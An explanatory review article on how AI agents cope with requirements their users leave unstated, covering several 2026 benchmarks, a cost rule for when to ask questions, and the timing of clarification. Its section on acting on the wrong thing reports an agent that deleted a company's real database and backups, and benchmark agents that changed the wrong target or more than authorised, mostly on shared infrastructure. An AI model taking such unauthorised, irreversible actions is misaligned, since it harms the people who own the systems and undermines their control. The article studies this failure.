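| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need to be right about 99% of the time on each. Much of the benefit of settling a few questions in advance comes from leaving the agent fewer to infer. If the owner answers five of the ten, an agent that is right 90% of the time on the rest has a 59% chance of building what she wants.

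The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which overstates the problem. If the shop doesn't sell gift cards, it doesn't matter whether the agent guessed right about them. A penny's difference in rounding may not matter to anyone, while a wrong guess about vouchers could cost £22 on a single order.

It also assumes that the guesses are independent, and TiGanEval's results show that they are not. If GPT-5.6 Sol had met each requirement independently with probability 48.8%, it would have met all five in

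0.488⁵ ≈ 2.8%

of the tasks, or about two of the 64. It actually completed seven. So the requirements it met were concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's were more spread out. It met slightly more requirements than Sol overall but completed only three tasks.

Part of the concentration comes from mixing two kinds of project. Sol met 64.0% of the requirements in the software tasks and 23.3% in the research tasks. If we apply the formula to each group separately and combine the results, it predicts that Sol would complete about 6.7% of all tasks, which is closer to the actual 10.9%. The remaining difference suggests that some software projects were easier to understand than others, or that an agent that understood one part of a project was more likely to understand the next.

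Concentration means that wrong guesses tend to come in groups, though it doesn't reduce their total number. If the shop's owner finds that the agent guessed wrong about vouchers, she has a reason to check refunds and delivery charges too.

### What developers leave out of their first instructions

TiGanEval's designers removed requirements on purpose. To see how often people leave them out in practice, Liu and colleagues also examined real programming sessions from a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The collection contains almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects, and it records everything the developers asked for and everything the agents did.

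Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions, in which the developer sent about 17 messages on average. Human annotators compared each session's first message with everything that turned out to be necessary by the end, and found the first message incomplete in 56 sessions. They then looked at the useful requirements that developers added later in those sessions, ignoring messages such as "continue." They judged that an agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of these requirements before the developer stated them.

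According to the paper's introduction, the agent could have inferred the requirements in that figure from the project, but the annotators also counted error messages and results from the session as evidence. Some of the requirements may therefore have become inferable only after the agent had built something that failed. The annotators also knew what each requirement was, because somebody had already stated it, and a requirement usually seems more obvious once we know it. So an agent that reads the first message and the project carefully could probably anticipate fewer than half of the missing requirements before it starts.

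The other 48% must include both views that developers held from the start but didn't mention and preferences they formed only when they saw a result. The annotation doesn't separate the two. Baumann and colleagues classified sessions by the developer's behavior, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker," who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Developers changed their goal partway through in only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that changes of goal explain few of the later requirements, although a developer with a stable goal can still have no opinion about the details until she sees them.

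Baumann and colleagues also found that in sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Many of these objections may have been about ordinary bugs rather than missing requirements.

The developers in the collection had installed a tool that publishes their sessions, so they are probably more enthusiastic about coding agents than most developers. They can also read code and notice when an agent has guessed wrong. A shop owner who can't read code would send fewer corrections, even if the agent made as many wrong guesses.

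### Requirements that models meet by default

An agent can also satisfy an unstated requirement without inferring anything about the requester, because it usually behaves that way. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the extent to which such habits meet unstated requirements. They studied developers who build products on a language model and control its behaviour with a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every customer request. In one of their examples, the prompt for a travel adviser may ask for a friendly tone but not mention that the model should remind people about visas.

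The researchers chose three jobs for the model: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each job, they collected 20 plausible requirements, partly from real prompts and partly by asking a model what might go wrong. At least one of three human annotators considered each requirement important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers then checked how often the model's answers met the ten stated requirements and the ten omitted ones.

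In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was highest, at 70.7%, for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Requesters most easily forget these conditional requirements, as the shop's owner forgot about returns. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left unstated.

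The study tests whether a model's habits match views that developers may hold but not state. The models learned nothing about any particular developer, so they could match only views that many people share. When developers want different things, a fixed habit must be wrong for some of them.

A model's default behavior can also change without warning. The researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3 on the same prompts. The new version did more than 20 points worse on requirements the prompt left out in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for requirements the prompt stated. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Rewording the prompt had a similar effect. The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement wasn't stated. A developer who finds in May that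 her travel adviser mentions visas can't rely on it to do so in August.

Stating every requirement solves the problem less well than one might expect. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a Llama model. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also seem to have lost track of requirements when nothing conflicted.

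Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left out those the model met anyway. On the Llama model, this raised performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But to use the program, a developer needs the whole list of requirements and a test for each one, so it helps with requirements she has thought of and decided not to write down. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may well be able to follow 19 instructions at once. That would make it safer to state every requirement, but it would not help a developer who never thought about visas.

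### Acting on the wrong thing

Most of the wrong guesses so far produce a worse product, which somebody can repair, but an agent with access to a running system can do permanent damage by guessing wrong. At PocketOS in 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the company's system when it deleted the real database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one reason for building UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 maintenance tasks such as deleting old branches of a project's code or undoing a faulty release.

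Each task has 32 versions, which differ only in the wording of the instruction. The researchers varied how clearly it stated the action, using four levels, and how clearly it identified the target, also using four. They also varied whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems:

4 × 4 × 2 = 32

This gives 2,208 instructions, which range in clarity from naming one exact target to using a phrase like "the old one" when several things fit. The agents acted without human approval, and a program compared the system before and after to identify what they had changed.

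Here the requester does know which branch she wants deleted but hasn't clearly said which. Unlike in TiGanEval, an agent may not be able to infer the answer from the evidence. If three branches are old, it can read the whole project and still not know which one she meant, so it would do better to stop than to guess.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a coding program and found that the agents often guessed. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or changed too much. (The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs, including those where the agent did nothing, is 27.0% to 46.3%.) When the instruction named an exact target, the agents did what the user wanted and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%, and three-quarters of the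 actions hit the wrong target.

A vague description of the action did less harm. Success fell from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest. An agent that knows exactly which release the user means can often infer from context what she wants done with it.

The agents took almost no account of how much damage they might cause. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. They exceeded what the user had authorised most often on infrastructure such as servers and monitoring, where they did so in 77.2% of runs. One reason is that such systems often share settings, so a change meant for one service also affects others.

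Missing information doesn't explain all of this. Even when the instructions specified the target exactly, the agent went beyond what the task needed in 31.4% of the runs where it took an action, although some of those instructions were vague about the action itself. Each task also allowed only one correct result, so an agent that found a reasonable alternative would have failed. The tests used fairly small or old models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, in simplified copies of real systems.

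### What a phone's owner takes for granted

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents would respect wishes that users consider too obvious to mention. In each of 205 situations, an agent controlled a simulated iPhone and could inspect its settings and apps but could not ask the user anything.

In one example, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's wireless earphones. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to combine the stereo channels, because each person would otherwise hear only one, and centre the phone's balance, which is set much louder on the right. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to resume it.

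The user has probably never thought about audio channels, but these steps follow from what she wants, so this situation resembles the double payment. Other situations are closer to views the user holds but hasn't stated. A user who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier presumably knows she doesn't want the supplier to read her colleagues' comments about prices. The collection includes both kinds of situation, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

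The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the situations, and 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. A typical situation has three to five requirements, so if the model met each one independently at that rate, it would meet all of them only 20% to 38% of the time. So here too, an agent that met one requirement was more likely to meet the others.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter analysed 156 runs in which an agent had met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. The agents often acted without first checking information such as the user's calendar or current settings. They turned on a feature but missed a setting it depended on, or made a permanent change without checking whether the user needed only a temporary one. These failures, like many in TiGanEval, came from not looking or not following up.

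The scores don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a situation only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The researchers also had to decide what a phone's owner takes for granted, and two other experts had to agree that each expectation was widely shared. Still, the researchers acknowledge that people of other ages or cultures may expect different things. An agent could also make things worse for someone who is deaf in one ear by changing the sound balance without telling them, unless it had checked for that too.

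### Do stronger models infer more?

Very weak models do badly at inferring requirements because they can't do the work at all. The four small models in TiGanEval completed almost nothing in the partial condition, but three of them also completed almost nothing with full instructions. Among models that can do the work, the evidence is mixed.

In Liu and colleagues' results, models that did about equally well with full instructions could differ a lot with partial ones. GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-v2.6-Pro completed 78.1% and 81.3% of the tasks with the whole specification, but 10.9% and 28.1% with only part of it. Inferring requirements therefore seems to be partly a separate ability from meeting them. It also may not improve with each newer model. In the phone situations, GPT-5 met all the requirements 44.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. More reasoning time added only about 1.5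 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and nothing for others. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had made the situations harder until models from the same families failed, which may have distorted these comparisons.

Yang and colleagues did find that a stronger model performed better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, reliably met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3.

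A higher success rate can also come from acting more often. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4 correctly completed 36.8% of its runs, more than any other model, so it would rank first on completed tasks alone. But it also changed the wrong thing or changed too much in 46.3% of its runs, again more than any other model, because it acted in 83% of them and hardly ever stopped to ask.

These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads the models in *SWE-Clar* (2026), where it delivered 67 of 100 programs compared with 57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents in that test could ask the client questions.

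## When should an agent ask, and does asking work?

An agent that can ask the client doesn't have to guess, but every question takes up the client's time and delays the work. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### The price of a question

Suppose an agent has to choose between refunding £32 and £16 for returns like Ruth's shoes, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would want £32. If it goes ahead with £32, it has a chance *p* = 30% of being wrong. If being wrong loses the shop *L* in total, guessing costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, and a correct answer removes the risk. So the agent should ask if

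p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. An earlier section used the same inequality to decide whether a clause was worth writing, with *p* as the chance that a case would arise.

Say a question costs £50, counting the owner's time and the delay. A wrong refund rule loses £16 on each return, and the shop handles 5,000 such returns a year. The agent's guess risks

0.3 × £16 × 5,000 = £24,000

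so it should ask. Whether the checkout rounds each item or only the total changes the price by a penny. With the same chance of error and 10,000 affected orders a year, that guess risks

0.3 × £0.01 × 10,000 = £30

which is less than the question costs. The agent should pick a method and record its choice where the owner can find it.

The number of returns matters as much as the size of the refund. A shop with only five such returns a year would risk £24, so the agent should also decide about refunds there without asking. Asking becomes worthwhile at 11 returns a year.

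A written record also reduces the loss from wrong guesses, because the owner can correct them. If she reads the record after a month and changes the refund rule, the risk falls from £24,000 to £2,000. That is still far more than £50, so the agent should ask anyway. A record also can't reverse a permanent action, such as deleting the wrong database.

The burden of a question varies too. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts of it: the question interrupts somebody, the work is delayed until they reply, and too many questions make users trust the agent less. An agent that sends ten questions together interrupts the owner only once, so the tenth question adds less burden than the first. Pu and colleagues think an ideal agent would ask whenever the expected value of the answer exceeds the burden of asking, though they don't try to measure that burden.

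The rule assumes that the agent has noticed the choice. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the loss, which for refunds means knowing how many students return things. Finally, it assumes that the owner can answer. If there is only a chance *q* that she can, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the condition becomes

q × p × L > c

If *q* is zero, the question is a waste of £50 however much money is at stake.

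### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* tested how much asking questions helps when the client has all the answers. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It can read the files and ask any number of questions to a client, played by another language model that has the complete requirements. Once the agent decides it knows enough, it has to build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the program passes all of the client's tests.

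The researchers ran two of the models with no questions, with questions, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | Passed without asking | Passed after asking | Passed with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between Luna's results with incomplete and complete requirements, and 52% of the gap for Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the best result after asking, at 67%, but it wasn't tested under the other two conditions, so we can't tell how much asking helped.

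The agents seem to have stopped asking too early. By the time they were ready to build, they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model, though they could still meet some of the others by combining partial answers with what they found in the files. They usually understood a requirement once the client had explained it fully. When the researchers tested them on such requirements, 3% to 6% of their answers were wrong and another 2% to 15% were incomplete. Asking about more requirements would therefore probably help the agents more than understanding the answers better.

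These were good conditions for asking. The client knew every answer and was always available, and the agents had instructions to ask about important details, such as how the client would run the program. Unlike a shop owner answering from memory, the client also had a third model checking each reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. Slightly more than half of those contained an error, even though the client model had the full requirements to consult.

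### Noticing that something is missing

Agents find fewer gaps when they aren't told to look for them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that agents already have ways to ask, since Claude Code has a tool for questioning the user and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. But Claude Code rarely asked for clarification in the real sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

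Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, and hid three to five facts essential to each. One task is to find the number of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick." In another, two sources conflict on whether administrators have a special privilege. The missing facts were nowhere in the files, and there were too many possibilities to guess. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the hidden facts and called any others irrelevant.

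The results for the software tasks were poor. A task counts as completed if the model succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Completed with all the facts | Completed when it had to ask | Hidden facts it asked about | Questions that concerned a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
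| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

A model that finds about a third of the hidden facts will nearly always fail, because it needs all of them. If it has a 36% chance of finding each of four facts independently, it finds all four less than 2% of the time. The models did better on database queries, where Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the hidden facts and completed 39.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.7% when it had all the facts.

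All four models are older than the best ones in SWE-Clar. The tasks are also a poor guide to how often agents fail on ordinary projects, because the researchers chose facts that nobody could infer. Many gaps in ordinary projects resemble those in TiGanEval, where an agent can find the answer by reading the records and asking would waste the owner's time.

Trinh and colleagues think the usual tests of coding ability are partly responsible. These tests give complete instructions and reward only working code, so a model that guesses a missing value correctly scores as well as one that asks. When the researchers trained a fairly small model with rewards for good questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

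Whether agents notice missing information also depends on how the request is worded. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from instructions that agents could follow. They found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase could cause more trouble than deleting it. An agent told to edit "the file" may confidently choose one, while an agent whose instructions mention no file may realise it needs to ask. Ambiguous phrases often led Ferrari to ask questions in his interviews, but an agent has no reason to ask about "the file" because the phrase fits almost any project.

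Some deletions leave an instruction that still looks complete. Pu and colleagues, for example, shorten "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users." An agent can carry out the shorter instruction perfectly and has no reason to ask about ages. The researchers discarded such cases because the result was a different task rather than an incomplete one. That makes sense for testing how agents ask, but the owner's sentence also looks complete even though it omits returns. LHAW's results therefore can't show whether an agent would notice that omission.

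### Comparing several programs

An agent may be able to detect an open choice without recognising it in the wording. *SWE-Clar* mentions ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system by Mu and colleagues that identifies ambiguous requirements and asks about them before it generates code. A system can find such ambiguities by writing several programs from the same instruction, running them on the same inputs and comparing the results, much as the shop could compare two programmers' work.

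Suppose an agent writes five programs for the student rule and runs each on the £110 basket with a £15 voucher. Two charge £73, two charge £76 and one charges £88. The different prices show that there is a choice to make about how vouchers apply, and they give the agent a concrete example to show the owner. The £15 gap between the highest and lowest prices is also part of what the agent needs to estimate the loss.

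The method works only where the model's guesses vary. If the model picks one reading with probability *a* and the other with probability 1 − *a*, the chance that *k* programs all agree, so that the choice goes unnoticed, is

*aᵏ* + (1 − *a*)*ᵏ*

If the model picks one of two readings 70% of the time and the other 30%, five programs will all agree 17% of the time, so comparing them reveals the choice the other 83%. If the split is 95 to 5, comparing them reveals the choice only 23% of the time. If the model always picks the same reading, generating more programs doesn't help. The method would miss the deleted age limit because every program would list all the users.

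The agent also has to test the right inputs. Five programs might implement three different refund rules, and the agent won't find out unless one of its tests includes a return. It can ask a model to generate unusual orders, but that only helps if the model includes a return among them.

The programs may also differ in ways that don't matter, such as in how they list two orders with the same date. An agent that asked about every difference would soon annoy the owner, so it still has to weigh the likely harm from a wrong guess against the bother of a question.

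### Too many questions and too few

LHAW shows that models differ widely in how often they ask. On repairs to real software projects, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%. (A task again counts as completed if one of three runs succeeds.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs, and its completion rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 finished well ahead of the other two models, although it had done no better than they did without questions.

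On shorter tasks, in which agents had to find and combine information with various tools, the extra questions helped much less. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 0.8, but their completion rates rose by 32 and 31 percentage points. Opus had the better policy if each question interrupts a busy person.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured waste by counting how many conversational turns an agent needed to settle each missing detail. OpenAI's GPT5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4.

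Trinh and colleagues penalise waste in their scoring. They combine the share of hidden facts an agent asks about, *R*, with the share of its questions that concern a hidden fact, *P*:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that discovers four of five hidden facts by asking 50 questions has *R* = 80% but *P* = 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. But the formula treats all questions alike, even though the owner would happily answer a few unnecessary ones to avoid a £24,000 mistake about refunds.

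The wording of a question also affects its value. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common was packing several questions into one. If an agent asks the owner, "Can students use vouchers, and does the £100 apply before or after them?" she may reply "Yes" and leave the second part unanswered. Sending several questions in one message is still sensible, as long as she can answer each separately.

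Agents adjust how often they ask when they know how much the user minds being interrupted. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 of the tool tasks, three times each, and changed only a note in the prompt. One version said the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. The model asked 266 questions, and the share of each task it got right rose by an average of 25.6 percentage points compared with having nobody to ask. Another version said the user was busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model then asked 124 questions, and the gain fell to 16.7 points.

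Sonnet also tended to ask when it needed to. It asked about once per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, and about once in five runs when agents could infer the information and the user was busy. The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests were much less sensitive to the damage a wrong guess could do.

### Before or after the first line of code

A wrong guess becomes harder to fix as the agent builds on it. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a blog post, describes a study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues of 3,553 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection. When developers stated a requirement after the agent had started editing, the resulting rework took about twice as much effort as comparable edits made for other reasons.

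Earlier questions might not have prevented all this rework, because some developers may not have known the requirement yet. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions, which found that developers rarely specified tasks fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured directly how the value of an answer changes with time. They expected it to fall as the agent committed itself:

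value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If that share is 60%, the answer should retain at most 40% of its original value.

To test this, they took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and gave the agent the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not it would have asked. They set each point as a percentage of the actions the same model needed with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded. The goal is what the agent should produce, an input is a file or data it should use, and a constraint is a rule or limit it should follow.

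| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Goal, software repairs | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Input, software repairs | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| Constraint, software repairs | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

On the short tool tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it late didn't help. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's results for software repairs contradict this. Even at 90%, agents with the answer did better than agents without it, perhaps because they could still rewrite the code. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of a model and a task, so small differences, such as the rise from 67% to 71%, are probably due to chance.

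Agents that decided for themselves when to ask didn't ask especially early. In 300 sessions of office work at a simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Agents can do worse when they are allowed to ask questions at any time. When *SWE-Clar* let two models go back to the client while coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%, although both could still have asked everything before they started. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. An agent that knows it can ask later might also start coding too soon. These were two of the lower-scoring models in the study, and a stronger one might cope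 better with interruptions.

An agent needs to look at the data before it can ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 explore the databases, its questions covered 61% of the hidden facts, compared with 11% when it had only the written task. For example, it had no reason to ask what counts as a quick pit stop until it had looked for a definition and found none.

These results are consistent if agents explore first, then ask, then build, which is the order that SWE-Clar's standard test required. For the student rule, an agent could read the refund code and last year's returns in a few minutes. It would find that the old code refunds the list price and that students return a lot of coats, and it could ask the owner a precise question before changing anything.

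Some questions will still come up later. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest emerged later. Freelancers may have been slow to ask about some of the later ones, and clients may not yet have decided on others.

### Requesters who don't know yet

A requester who has no view may answer a direct question with "I'm not sure" or make up an answer on the spot. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly in writing and drawing. In the paper's example, a requester asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. One draft seems too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several more attempts that she wants it to be restrained but still personally revealing.

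Kim and colleagues built simulated users who start with broad wishes. For example, a user might want a poem about an animal without yet knowing that she wants it to be about a cat. She can mention the cat only after the model asks about it specifically or shows her something close enough. The researchers then trained two small language models on conversations with these users, rewarding a reply for each new wish it helped a user discover.

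Models that mainly asked open questions did badly, because the simulated users couldn't answer them. In the story-writing test, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions scored 37.3 for uncovering users' wishes, slightly below the ordinary Llama's 38.2. The best version trained by Kim and colleagues scored 42.4. It offered alternatives when the user was vague, then worked on one of them once the user had a clearer idea. The study's design somewhat favours this approach, since the researchers built the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions.

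In a test with 75 real people, 84% of those who wrote with the trained model rated the interaction at least eight out of ten, compared with 80% for the same model without the training. If the groups were equal, the difference is one person. But the trained model's users tended to be satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some thought it had anticipated what they wanted.

The agent could help the shop's owner in the same way, by showing her Ruth's order with a £32 refund and with a £16 one instead of asking her for a refund policy. It should also show the coat's final price each time, since her choice may depend on whether she looks at the refund or the price.

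A prototype can show her more than a single case. The agent could run last October's returns through both rules and report how much each would have cost the shop and how many students would have been refunded less than they paid. This takes longer than sending a question, but the agent can do most of the work without her, and the refunds may be worth thousands of pounds.

If the owner has no view, *p* in the rule for asking has to be the chance that she would reject the agent's choice once she understood it, because she had no intention for the agent to miss. And *q* depends partly on which question the agent asks, because the owner may be able to answer one about Ruth's order even if she couldn't answer one about refunds in general.

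But the options an agent shows can also steer her. If it offers £32 and £40, she will probably choose £32 and may never consider £16 or shop credit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when users have no initial direction, the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. Their method can't measure this influence, because the simulated users' wishes exist from the start and the model can only help uncover them.

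A finished-looking prototype adds to the problem. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result. The owner might accept a working checkout that refunds £32, even though she would have questioned the same rule in a rough example. Some participants in the study also found the trained model's suggestions standardised or overwhelming, so more options aren't always better.

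The researchers read the 75 conversations and found only four in which a person reversed an earlier preference. This suggests that most people were comfortable with their earlier choices. But it can't rule out steering, because a person who accepts the first option she sees has no earlier preference to reverse.
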